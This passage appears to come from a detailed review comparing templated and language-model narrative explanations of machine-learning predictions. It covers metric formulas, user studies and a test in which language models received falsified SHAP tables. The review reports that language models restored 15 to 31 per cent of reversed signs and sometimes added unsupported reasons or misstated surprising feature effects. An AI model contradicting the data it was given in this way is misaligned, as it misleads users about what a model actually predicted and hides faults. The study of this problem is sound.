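Five of the remaining formulas use a decay rate, r. Cedro and Martens measure the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two together, and so on, and fit the curve y = A × rˣ + C to the results. A lower r means that the text becomes predictable faster. They expect this in a good narrative because context builds up, but the template has the lower rate, 0.13 against the story's 0.15. The template's perplexity falls with every added sentence, from 491.33 to 4.65, while the story's falls from 117.86 to 17.79, rises to 20.97 and ends at 15.10.

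Cedro and Martens attribute the template's fast fall to repetition. To correct for this, they divide r by the square of another quantity, different in each formula:

| Formula | Calculation | Better | Story | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Structure Rate | relative rise in perplexity after shuffling | higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fluency-Diversity Rate | (share of distinct word pairs)² / ln PPL | higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
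| Diversity-adjusted rate | r / (share of distinct word pairs)² | lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Connectives-adjusted rate | r / (connectives per word)² | lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| Cause-effect-adjusted rate | r / (causal markers per word)² | lower | 222.57 | undefined |
| Type-token-adjusted rate | r / (share of different words)² | lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Verb-adjusted rate | r / (share of verbs)² | lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

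The story does better in every row. But the template does better on r alone, so the story's lead in the last five rows comes entirely from the divisors, which are counts of words and word pairs. Cedro and Martens criticise an earlier evaluation for counting greetings such as "hello" to measure how sociable an explanation is. Their own formula for cause and effect counts 19 words and phrases, including "because", "so" and "in turn".

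The story contains three of the 19 words and phrases (the paper mentions only one), and the score counts all three equally. "As a result" and "therefore" introduce the overall balance of the contributions, which does follow from them arithmetically. "In turn" makes the effects of the loan's purpose and the applicant's sex seem to follow from her renting a home, but nothing in the attributions connects them. The template contains none of the 19, so calculating its score would mean dividing by zero. Cedro and Martens take this as a sign that the template gives no account of cause and effect. But the template is only about 70 words long, and adding "so" and "therefore" would give it a score of about 170, better than the story's, if the decay rate stayed the same.

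### A text that explains nothing

Cedro and Martens show that simple counts are easy to game by writing a paragraph of tautologies, in which "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The paragraph does very well on standard language measures. It has more distinct word pairs than the story (0.94 against 0.92), nearly twice the share of verbs and a higher density of connectives. Its vocabulary is slightly less varied, and its perplexity of 17.37 is only a little higher than the story's. It also beats the template on everything except perplexity, although only the template reports real contributions.

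Cedro and Martens use this result to argue for their new formulas but don't report the paragraph's scores on them. Two of those scores can be worked out from figures in the paper. The paragraph's Fluency-Diversity Rate is 0.94² / ln 17.37, or 0.31, which ties with the story. Its cause-effect score must be below 84, because it has seven causal markers in 64 words and r is always below 1. That is far better than the story's 222.57. So at least two of the seven new formulas fail the test that Cedro and Martens set for the old ones.

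### Templates against language models on six datasets

The benchmark covers reoffending, credit, strokes, diabetes, football matches and school results, with 30 cases from each dataset. A random forest made the predictions, GPT-4.1 wrote the language-model texts, and Llama 3.1 8B computed the perplexities.

The template comes from TalkToModel, a chat system that lets people ask questions about a model in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which uses a language model only to translate each question into a command. Other software then runs the command and puts the result into fixed wording. The paper compares TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard, not with narrative explanations, and reports that 73 per cent of the healthcare workers in the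 study said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel.

TalkToModel explains a single prediction in one long sentence with a clause for each feature. Shuffling sentences requires more than one, so Cedro and Martens gave each feature its own sentence and called the result Templated Explanation. They compared both versions with five kinds of language-model text: XAIstories, the single-sentence Explingo, a Zero-Shot variant of Explingo that allows several sentences, and versions of XAIstories and Explingo with the four rules added.

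According to Cedro and Martens, the new formulas give templates worse scores than the other texts across the datasets. Their detailed results are more mixed. The language models clearly win on the Fluency-Diversity Rate. On German Credit, the two best systems score 0.42 and the template scores 0.25. But the template has the best connectives score on four of the six datasets and the best verb score on three, probably because nearly all its sentences contain "is", "and" and "has". It ranks first on three of the seven measures on German Credit. It beats XAIstories even in the shuffling test on the reoffending data (0.15 against 0.13) and the stroke data (0.24 against 0.22).

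The overall ranking makes the gap look wider, because a system with no score on a measure counts as tied for last. Single-sentence texts have no score on six of the seven measures, so TalkToModel and the original Explingo rank at the bottom whatever they contain. For example, the TalkToModel and Templated Explanation texts have practically the same words and differ mainly in punctuation, yet Templated Explanation rates as significantly more narrative on two measures (p = 0.006 for each).

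Apart from the comparisons with single-sentence systems, little of the separation is statistically significant. Templated Explanation differs significantly from only two of the four multi-sentence language-model texts, and only on the Fluency-Diversity Rate. The texts may still differ in how narrative they are. With seven systems and six datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 3.7 places to count as significant, and a real difference could easily be smaller.

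The evidence for the four rules has the same weakness. Explingo with the rules scores significantly higher on the shuffling test than the original Explingo, which had no score there. But the Zero-Shot variant, which doesn't use the rules, also scores significantly higher than the original, and it doesn't differ significantly from the version with the rules on any measure. Both variants write several sentences, which seems to explain the improvement. Adding the rules to XAIstories changed little, which Cedro and Martens attribute to the fact that its prompt already included an instruction to write a narrative.

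None of the formulas takes the attribution table as an input, so agreeing with the table does not raise a story's score. On German Credit, Explingo with the rules has the best shuffling score, 0.27, although it explained a high-risk rating that the loan applicant never received. XAIstories with the rules has the best cause-effect score there. Its story treats the applicant's age as a possible drawback, although it counted in her favour, and ends by suggesting that "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", a trend for which the table contains no evidence.

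Form and accuracy may sometimes conflict. *Explingo* (2024), the paper that introduced the original system, reports that putting more example texts in the prompt can improve style but reduce correctness.

### What could justify a "because"

Cedro and Martens treat agreement with the attributions as a separate question. They accept that the checks by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues can test it, and object only that those checks can't distinguish narratives from descriptions. Separating the two questions is reasonable as long as somebody tests both, but it leaves out any reasons the narrative adds, which can't be checked against the table. Cedro and Martens acknowledge that perplexity can vary with punctuation and with the language model used to measure it, and that they relied on automatic scores instead of large-scale human assessment. They want user studies to find out whether higher scores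 go with better understanding and more accurate decisions.

The second rule calls for "the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" without specifying where the causes should come from. The prompts supply only descriptions of the data and the task, the prediction, the feature values and the SHAP values. A language model can use these to write that some contributions outweighed others, but it has to draw on general knowledge for anything more, as the XAIstories prompt explicitly instructs.

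Software can compute some of the missing information, though. Suppose a large loan alone raises a model's estimate of bad risk by 10 points, a lack of savings alone raises it by 5, and the two together raise it by 25. The extra 10 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. SHAP divides them equally, so the table shows 15 points for the loan and 10 for the lack of savings. A second model that always adds 15 for a large loan and 10 for a lack of savings would produce the same table. "The size of the loan counted for more because she had no savings" is true only of the first model. A writer who sees only the SHAP values can't tell which model is in use, and needs the interaction as well to know whether the sentence is true.

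Counterfactuals can support a different kind of "because". Suppose a program lowers an applicant's loan from 5,000 to 3,000 EUR, changes nothing else, and finds that the refusal becomes an approval. It is then fair to write that the model refused her because of the amount, though this may not be the only reason, since other changes might have had the same result. Like the contribution of the bug reports in the subscription example, this reason is a fact about the model, not about the world.

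TalkToModel, the source of the plain list in the benchmark, already has commands for interactions, counterfactuals and what-if changes. In one conversation from Slack and colleagues, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of patients over 30, and for 69.9 per cent when the program raises everyone's body mass index by 10. TalkToModel reports both figures in fixed wording. Its weak point is translating users' questions into commands. The best version produced exactly the right command for only 64 to 77 per cent of test questions, depending on the dataset, so a user can get a correct answer to a different question from the one they asked.

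## Experiments that compare templated text with freer text

Fixed replies like TalkToModel's are easy to compare directly with freer text, because researchers can keep the conversation and replace only the system's answer. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, uses this method on real conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. Such comparisons are rare, and even the recent experiment by Truss and colleagues did not include templated text.

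### Two replies to the same question

Feustel and colleagues took 20 exchanges from the records of their older system, which answered people's questions with templates. They took five for each of four kinds of explanation: SHAP values, counterfactuals, similar past cases, and arguments from written domain knowledge. For each exchange, they gave GPT the prediction, the conversation so far, the question and the explanation behind the original reply, and told it to write a new reply using nothing else. The paper calls the model GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople from the researchers' personal networks rated the original and new replies from 1 to 5.

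| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, GPT | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all replies | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Factual correctness, domain knowledge only | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

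Experts and laypeople both liked GPT's replies much better, but the experts found them less correct. According to the abstract, laypeople found them more correct, but the gap was only 0.2 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.42). For the SHAP replies, laypeople also rated GPT's as less correct, though that gap isn't significant either (p = 0.093), and they still preferred GPT's overall.

The SHAP errors occurred because GPT sometimes followed the usual convention and treated blue bars as negative. To help lay users, the researchers had flipped the bar chart's axis to match the prediction, so that positive bars could point towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this change, but GPT did not always apply it. The German Credit texts also had sign errors. Where the explanation was already prose, as with domain knowledge, GPT's version was as correct as the template.

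The 2.2-point gap on SHAP comes from five exchanges and 20 expert ratings of each kind of reply, so two or three bad replies could account for much of it. Raters also barely agreed about correctness. Agreement among the three most consistent raters in each group was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts agreed somewhat better on the SHAP replies (0.30).

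GPT received the same input as the template but could add information of its own. Raters were told to mark any information from outside the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible. An added reason would therefore lower GPT's correctness score but might raise its usefulness score. Feustel and colleagues also admit that their templates were sometimes technical and unpolished. Even the experts rated the templates below 3 for usefulness, so part of GPT's lead comes from the templates' poor writing.

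### When the free text has more to say

The problem of extra content is clearer in a study of film recommendations, *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*. Albert, Balfroid and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers at a summer workshop to compare three explanations of the same recommendation. In the paper's example, the template explanation is that the system recommended *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 1* because it is from the 2010s, like *A Quiet Place*. For the second explanation, a language model rephrased that sentence. For the third, the language model received a graph of 16 facts about films and had to work out the reason itself.

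The graph version got the best ratings on the questionnaire's seven goals, which included trust, transparency and persuasiveness. Participants said it was more detailed and more pleasant to read. But one of the 16 facts is that *Mockingjay* is the sequel to *Catching Fire*, which is a much better reason to recommend a film than the decade it came out in, and a template could easily include that fact too.

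The rephrased template is the fairer test of wording, but Albert and colleagues single out only the graph version in their discussion. They also warn that 25 people with widely varying opinions can't support firm conclusions. Even rephrasing doesn't keep the content fixed, because the film titles often led the language models to add facts, most of them accurate. Albert and colleagues suggest preventing this by replacing the titles with placeholder labels. A program could restore the real titles afterwards, and the same method should work for the features of a loan application.

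A larger study by Lubos and colleagues seems to have the same ambiguity. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) reports that its 97 participants rated language-model explanations higher than templates for trust and satisfaction. According to a review, *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), participants liked the context and background knowledge in those explanations. This supports richer explanations, regardless of who or what writes them. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues had 326 people rate several types of explanation from one recommender. A language model wrote all the types, and the researchers varied the information it received, so the study tests the effect of content and doesn't compare templates with freer text.

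LLM judges also scored hand-made templates below generated texts in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study of whether machine-written explanations can teach people a strategy. The judges faulted the templates for too little context and depth. When the researchers chose explanations for human learners, they put technical correctness above the judges' scores.

### Guessing what the model predicted

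In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) used a task with right answers, not only ratings. They computed an attribution for every word in the inputs to two classifiers, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and one that sorts news articles into four topics. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then read each text with an explanation and guessed the classifier's prediction. The explanation was a heatmap, a template that named the most important words and phrases, or a text by GPT-3.5 from which the researchers had removed the predicted label.

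| Measure | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, all reviews | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses, reviews the classifier got wrong | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Correct guesses, all news articles | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct guesses, news the classifier got wrong | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness from 1 to 7, reviews | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Helpfulness from 1 to 7, news | 4.65 | 5.63 |

On the news articles, people found GPT's text clearly more helpful but guessed slightly worse with it. On the reviews, they guessed better with it, especially where the classifier had made a mistake.

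GPT's advantage on reviews probably came from its own reading of the review, which no attribution contained, and had little to do with narrative. Its explanations expressed doubt about 55 per cent of the classifier's wrong predictions on reviews, for example by saying that the prediction was hard to understand. A review has only two possible labels, so a reader who learns that the prediction looks odd can pick the opposite of the obvious one. With four news topics, the same doubt still leaves three options, and GPT's explanations expressed doubt about only 23 per cent of the wrong predictions there. Feldhus and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits both results.

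The GPT texts therefore differed from the templates in content. GPT added associations, such as a remark that certain words go with positive emotions, to 47.5 per cent of the review texts and 90 per cent of the news texts. It also made errors that the template can't make. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5 per cent of the review texts, apparently because it confused them with negative sentiment, and it once changed "good premise" to "bad premise". The participants who filled in a final questionnaire found the templates quicker to read but valued associations and context.

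### Loan decisions with a scripted chat and a free one

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on how people use the two kinds of text. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications. Each person decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and decided again. One group could explore the prediction through a chat with buttons and scripted messages. Another had a chat in which GPT-4 chose the explanations and wrote the replies. Both chats used the same five explanation methods, including SHAP.

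People's final decisions matched the AI's 89 per cent of the time with both the scripted chat and the GPT-4 chat. When people had been right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 57 per cent of the time with no explanation, 29 per cent with a plain dashboard showing the same explanations as the chats, 23 per cent with the scripted chat and 11 per cent with GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore appears to have increased overreliance, in which people switch to a wrong prediction. However, the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, and although GPT-4 did significantly worse than the dashboard, the gap between the two chats was not significant.

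He and colleagues also compared the three features each person named as most important with SHAP's ranking. The match was significantly worse with GPT-4 than with the scripted chat. This is a doubtful measure of understanding, because people seem to have named the features behind their own decisions. Someone can understand a model's priorities without sharing them.

The result is a reason to worry about free text, but it is hard to attribute to the wording alone because the groups differed in other ways. People with GPT-4 could type any question, so they probably saw different explanations from the people with buttons, and they spent longer on the study (62 minutes on average, compared with 52). He et al. also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan.

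### The same content in another form

*Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024) studied 39 participants who learned about the training data of an AI hiring tool, either by reading a story or by asking questions through an interface, and then wrote a critique of the tool. According to the study's project page, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), both versions contained the same information at a matched reading level and similar length. Participants who read the story made more connections between issues. Those who asked questions wrote more precise critiques and felt more in control, but missed problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

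The question-and-answer version contained the same information but showed it only on request, so not all of its users read everything. The broader critiques may simply come from having read everything, which a template also makes people do. The study also concerns a dataset, which has more of a history to tell than a single prediction does.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a British algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The explanations used Occlusion-1, a simple attribution method that resets one feature to a healthy baseline and records how far the prediction moves. Some participants saw the results as a bar chart, and others saw the same numbers in templated lines, such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)".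 Everyone also saw a SHAP chart. The study did not include a narrative explanation.

Among 94 members of the public, the templated text scored 6.55 out of 10 for how well people thought they understood it, and the chart of the same numbers scored 5.49, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Among 69 medical students, the scores were nearly equal (6.73 and 6.81). Trust in the text and the chart didn't differ significantly in either group.

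Rago and colleagues found that bullet points with no storyline and no added reasons increased participants' sense that they understood. At least some of the advantage that stories had over charts in the SHAPstories surveys could therefore come from using words at all.

Participants' actual understanding was poor. When they had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, the odds reported for a typical participant correspond to between 24 and 39 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The templated lines are accurate, but readers can easily mistake the contributions for shares of the total risk. The patient in the example has a total risk of 31.9 per cent, yet the six contributions add up to about 108 percentage points. Each contribution is the change from resetting one feature while the others stay in place, and such changes need not add up to the total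 as SHAP values do.

### The same form with other content

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, ran by far the largest of these experiments and varied only the content of the explanations. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults five credit card applications that an algorithm had helped to decide. Participants accepted or challenged each decision and earned money for correct answers. Three of the five decisions were wrongful rejections.

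Every message from the fictional lender opened with the same text, followed by a table, and none was written as a story. The data version listed all six facts the algorithm could have used, next to the average for past applicants. The features version listed only the facts it did use, with their importance and direction, much as a templated explanation would. A combined version added averages and sources to the features version, and the last version also printed the decision rule. The last three columns below give the difference from the data version in percentage points.

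| Outcome | Data | Features | Combined | Combined and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that the algorithm ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew the algorithm's role in the decision | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
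| Knew the direction of a feature's effect | 86% | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Knew which change would help most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident to challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt better informed and more confident but caught fewer of its mistakes. In the case where the algorithm ignored income, the rejected applicant earned £280,000 a year. The data version showed this next to an average of £43,166, where it was hard to miss. The other versions left income out of the table because the algorithm hadn't used it, although everyone could see it in the applicant's profile. Belton and colleagues suggest that details of the logic may also lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule makes sense.

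Two of the comprehension questions show how such a test can mismeasure understanding. In the data group, 86 per cent correctly answered the question about the direction of a feature's effect, although their table didn't give directions. The research note describes this question as being about debt-collection accounts, while the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) prints one about annual income, but participants could answer either one using common sense. On the question about the algorithm's role, fewer than half of the participants picked the right description, even though every message stated that the tool doesn't make decisions on its own. The printed rule ends with an instruction to accept or reject the application, which probably made the process sound automatic.

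A few table rows changed people's success rate at spotting a mistake by up to 20 percentage points. If a narrative also adds facts or reasons, an effect of that size is not evidence about narrative form.

### An experiment that would separate form from added reasons

Researchers could write three texts from each loan applicant's feature attributions: a templated text, a narrative that links the features without adding reasons, and the same narrative with reasons added. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the narrative form, and comparing the two narratives would show the effect of the added reasons.

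The experiment needs a good template, one that states which outcome each feature favours and totals the two sides. Otherwise it will repeat the uneven comparison in Feustel and colleagues' dialogues. Someone also has to check all three texts against the table, or a reversed sign in one narrative will look like a weakness of narratives in general.

The plain narrative is the hardest to write. It can compare contributions and explain how they balance, but it can't invent a sequence. If it mentions a computed interaction between two features, the template should mention it too. An advocate of narrative might object that a text this restricted is hardly a story. If so, the case for narrative rests mostly on the added reasons, which a template can also give in separate sentences. Testing a fourth version, a template with those reasons added, would show whether reasons work better inside a story.

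Each participant should see only one version, and every version should cover the same applicants, including some for whom the model was wrong. A careful reader must be able to catch some of those errors, like the ignored income in the FCA trial. The questions should include features whose effects go against common sense, like the missing checking account in the credit model of Van den Bulck and colleagues, so that participants can't use common sense to guess the answers.

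The FCA calculated that it needed 2,215 people per version to reliably detect a 5-point difference from a baseline of 50 per cent, with one outcome per person. Detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly a quarter as many people per version, or about 1,600 in total for three versions.

If people answer more questions correctly with the plain narrative than with the template, Cedro and Martens are right that form helps. If the added reasons raise trust and make people follow more of the wrong predictions, with no gain in correct answers, they persuade without informing. The reasons could also be useful, because one that sounds absurd may alert a reader to a bad prediction they would have accepted with a bare "+0.13". Only the cases where the model was wrong can show which effect is larger.

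## What language models add when the attributions are falsified

An experiment of that kind requires checking every text against its attribution table, which is slow by hand. In December 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the check in the first study to measure added reasons separately from errors. They also gave language models tables with the order and signs reversed, to see whether the stories would follow the false tables. The study compares language models with one another and with human writers, and it compares stories from true tables with stories from false ones. It does not include templates or readers' judgments of the texts.

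### Reasons on request

Each language model received a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the predicted probability and a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values. For each feature, the table gave its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average in the training data and a short description. The prompt asked for a coherent story of about ten sentences, without lists. The story had to make clear how important each feature was and whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and briefly suggest why it might have had that effect.

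Added reasons are therefore part of the design, including the one in the earlier example about fouls, that people dislike aggressive play. Such a reason proves little, because general knowledge about football can support either sign. In another example from the same paper, the reason added for the number of attempts on goal is that more attempts "generally indicate a more aggressive and dominant performance", which is supposed to be good for a team. Both reasons sound plausible on their own, but together they let aggressive play count for or against a team.

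### Turning the story back into a table

A second language model, the extractor, reads the finished story along with the names and descriptions of the features, but it doesn't see the SHAP values. For each feature in the story it records four things:

1. the rank, meaning how important the story makes the feature;
2. the sign, meaning whether the story has it raising or lowering the score;
3. the value, if the story states one;
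4. the added reason, in a single sentence, if there is one.

A simple program then compares the ranks, signs and values with the original table. Each gets its own accuracy score from the same formula:

accuracy = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − m)

Here n is the number of features in the story and m is the number for which the extractor found nothing to record. The sum runs over the remaining features. δ is 1 if the extracted entry xⱼ matches the table's entry xⱼ* and 0 if it doesn't.

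In one football match, the four features in order of importance are goals, attempts, corners and shots on target. Suppose every direction in a story is correct, but the story ranks corners above attempts. The extractor then returns the ranks 1, 3, 2, 4 instead of the table's 1, 2, 3, 4. Two of the four ranks match, so rank accuracy is 2/4 = 0.5, while sign accuracy is 4/4 = 1. If the story states only the number of goals and attempts, and both are correct, value accuracy is 2/(4 − 2) = 1.

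A single swap thus removes half the marks for rank. Moving the last feature to the front would remove all of them, even though the other three would still be in the right order relative to each other. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn about this double counting and suggest measures that compare the whole ordering instead.

The scoring is lenient in other respects. It doesn't penalize a story for leaving out numbers. It also skips any feature that isn't in the data, so an invented feature wouldn't lower the score, though this was reportedly rare. The added reasons get no accuracy score because the table has nothing to compare them with.

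### Can the extractor be trusted?

The extractor was GPT-4o, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it in two ways. In the first test, they shuffled the SHAP values among the four features before GPT-4o wrote each of 60 stories, then compared the stories with the unshuffled tables. The extractor reported a wrong rank or sign in all 60. This is reassuring, but the test was not very hard. A random shuffle of four items leaves only one in place on average, so most of the stories contained several errors, and the extractor needed to find only one to pass. The test doesn't show how often it would catch a single reversed sign.

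They then ran the extractor on the 60 stories they had written themselves, and it flagged eight. Seven contained real mistakes or left the order or direction unclear, and one was a false alarm. They took the other 52 to be correct because the extractor had missed nothing in the first test.

Later checks gave broadly similar results. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by a newer language model against the stories by hand and found 94 entirely correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports more trouble with false alarms, especially about rank. One of its football stories says that ball possession "slightly" improved a team's odds and that the team's 13 attempts gave a "minor" boost. The story mentions the features in the right order, but it's unclear which of those two words means more, and some extractors got the ranking wrong.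 Published rank scores are therefore probably a little too low.

### The scores of 2024

Four language models and the researchers each explained the same 60 predictions, with 20 about football matches, 20 about students and 20 about loan applicants. The ranges cover four runs.

| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4–97.5% | 98.3–98.7% | 96.2–98.7% |
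| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9–90.8% | 98.3–98.8% | 98.2–98.4% |
| Mistral Large | 83.8–86.7% | 98.3–99.6% | 98.1–98.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0–82.9% | 96.2% | 99.4–100% |
| Researchers | 93.6–96.6% | 97.1–97.5% | 93.3–95.4% |

The researchers wrote their stories only once, so the spread in their row must come from the extractor. That spread is three points of rank accuracy, so small differences between the models' rank scores are weak evidence that the models differ.

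Three of the four models made slightly fewer sign errors than the researchers. Out of 240 signs per run, the researchers got six or seven wrong, while GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral Large got one to four wrong. Some of the human "errors" were unclear sentences rather than false ones, but on these tables the language models were clearly not worse than careful human writers.

These figures are now out of date. Van den Bulck and colleagues apply the same formula to newer models and find sign accuracy from 71 per cent for a small model to 99 per cent for the best.

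The figures also depend on the prompt. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried a shorter prompt with the same data but less detailed instructions on, for example, how to use rank and sign. Sign accuracy fell from 97.5 to 89.6 per cent for GPT-4o and from 95.8 to 76.8 per cent for Llama, and rank accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all four models. So an error rate measured with one company's prompt may be a poor guide to the errors in another company's stories, even if both use the same language model.

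### Reversing the table

For the falsification test, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues changed the table before the language model saw it. They turned the order of the four features upside down and gave each feature the opposite sign, but left the facts about the match alone:

| Feature | Value (average) | True contribution | Falsified contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 2 (1.3) | +0.134 | −0.031 |
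| Attempts | 8 (12.3) | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| Corners | 3 (4.8) | −0.042 | +0.051 |
| Shots on target | 4 (3.8) | −0.031 | +0.134 |

According to the false table, scoring two goals hurt the team, while having few attempts and few corners helped. The language model had to write its story from this table, but the program scored the story against the true one, so a story that followed the false table perfectly would get 0 for both rank and sign.

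Rank accuracy was indeed close to zero, between 1 and 6 per cent. Sign accuracy was not:

| Language model | Signs reversed, true tables | Signs restored, false tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

Between 15 and 31 per cent of the signs the language models reported matched the original table, which they had never seen. Ordinary errors would account for a few of these matches, since getting a false sign wrong restores the true one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues put this share at about 4 per cent, a high estimate for every model except Llama. The contrast is clearest in the loan stories. Over four runs, GPT-4o got all 320 signs right with the true tables, but with the false tables it contradicted 115 of the 320 signs it was given.

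The language models followed the false order but often not the false signs, so they weren't simply ignoring the table. Corners could plausibly matter more than attempts, but it makes no sense for a goal to lower a team's chances.

The rate for signs that look absurd may be higher than 31 per cent, because some of the false signs look reasonable. In the match above, the team had slightly more shots on target than average, and the true table counts this slightly against it. The falsified table counts it in the team's favour, which makes more sense, so a writer relying on common sense would leave the sign unchanged.

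Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried to spot the false stories by comparing them with stories the researchers had written. They converted every story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the researchers' version of the same case. Stories from true tables scored 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Stories from false tables scored at most 0.011 lower, since a story about goals and corners uses much the same words whether they raise or lower the prediction.

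### Which signs came back

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pooled 320 stories about students to see where the restored signs occurred. The rate of restoration was highest for the number of classes the student had failed in the past. This fits the idea that the language models were correcting signs that sounded wrong, because it's hard to think of a reason why failing classes would help someone pass. It's easier to argue that going out a lot could either help or hurt.

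The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. Restored signs mostly matched common sense because most of the original signs did, and any change to a reversed sign brings back the original. Only the difference between features is informative, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues more or less concede.

They suggest that the cause may be a known problem called a knowledge conflict, in which the text given to a language model contradicts what it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the statement that the capital of France is London. Language models often answer such questions from their training instead. The conflict is less clear-cut in a SHAP story, because the table states only that failing classes raised this model's estimate, not that failing is good for students. The first claim is compatible with what the language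 model has learned, but the request for a reason why the feature "could have contributed" makes the two easy to confuse. The experiment doesn't settle whether the request is to blame, because the prompt always included it. Running the false tables again without the request would be an easy way to find out.

Part of the result could have another explanation. With every sign reversed at once, the false table looks a lot like a true table for the opposite outcome. A language model might reasonably have misread the signs as referring to losing the award and reversed all four. But that alone wouldn't explain why past failures stand out from the other features. The paper doesn't report whether signs were restored one at a time or all four together in a story, which would help test this explanation.

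The extractor could also have restored the signs. It is a language model too, and presumably has the same biases about goals and failed classes. If a story says that a clean record lowered a student's chances, the extractor might record that it raised them. The test with shuffled tables wouldn't have revealed this, since a wrong rank was enough to flag a story. However, the same extractor handled all four models, and Mistral Large's rate was only about half of GPT-4o's. Unless Mistral Large stated the counterintuitive signs much more clearly, the extractor can't explain that difference, so at least some of the restored signs were in the stories themselves.

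Nobody gave the false tables to human writers, so people might do the same. A template wouldn't. It would print "goals: −0.031" without hesitation.

### When the odd sign is real

Real attribution tables can have one or two surprising entries among mostly sensible ones, but they don't have every sign reversed. There is evidence that language models change these surprising entries too. He and Martens read 31 stories with errors, out of 100 that DeepSeek-V3 had written from true tables, and sorted the errors by cause. Surprising feature effects were one of the two main categories, and the other was errors with no identifiable cause. One story described a student's lack of family support as a drawback, although it had raised the student's predicted chance of passing. GPT-4 made the same mistake about the same feature in the SHAPstory discussed earlier.

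A later paper, *DISSOLVR* (2026), presents a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve. It compares stories about the trained model with stories about a copy with random settings, using otherwise identical prompts. Across 30 cases, the two sets of stories had very little in common, which shows that the language model used the numbers and didn't just recite general chemistry. But a text can depend heavily on its table and still contradict it wherever the table sounds wrong. The stories from the falsified football and loan tables also followed most of what they were given.

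Those are the entries a user most needs to see. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Doctors would expect the opposite, and when Caruana and colleagues looked into the data, they concluded that asthma patients probably did better because they tended to get prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was very accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't been treated.

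The researchers could find this fault because the model's graph for asthma showed it. A templated explanation would also show it, by listing asthma as lowering the risk, and a doctor might well ask why. A narrative that described the patient's asthma as adding to the risk would read better but hide the fault. Nobody has tested narratives on this model, but "asthma lowers the risk of death" is the kind of statement that came back reversed in the falsification test.

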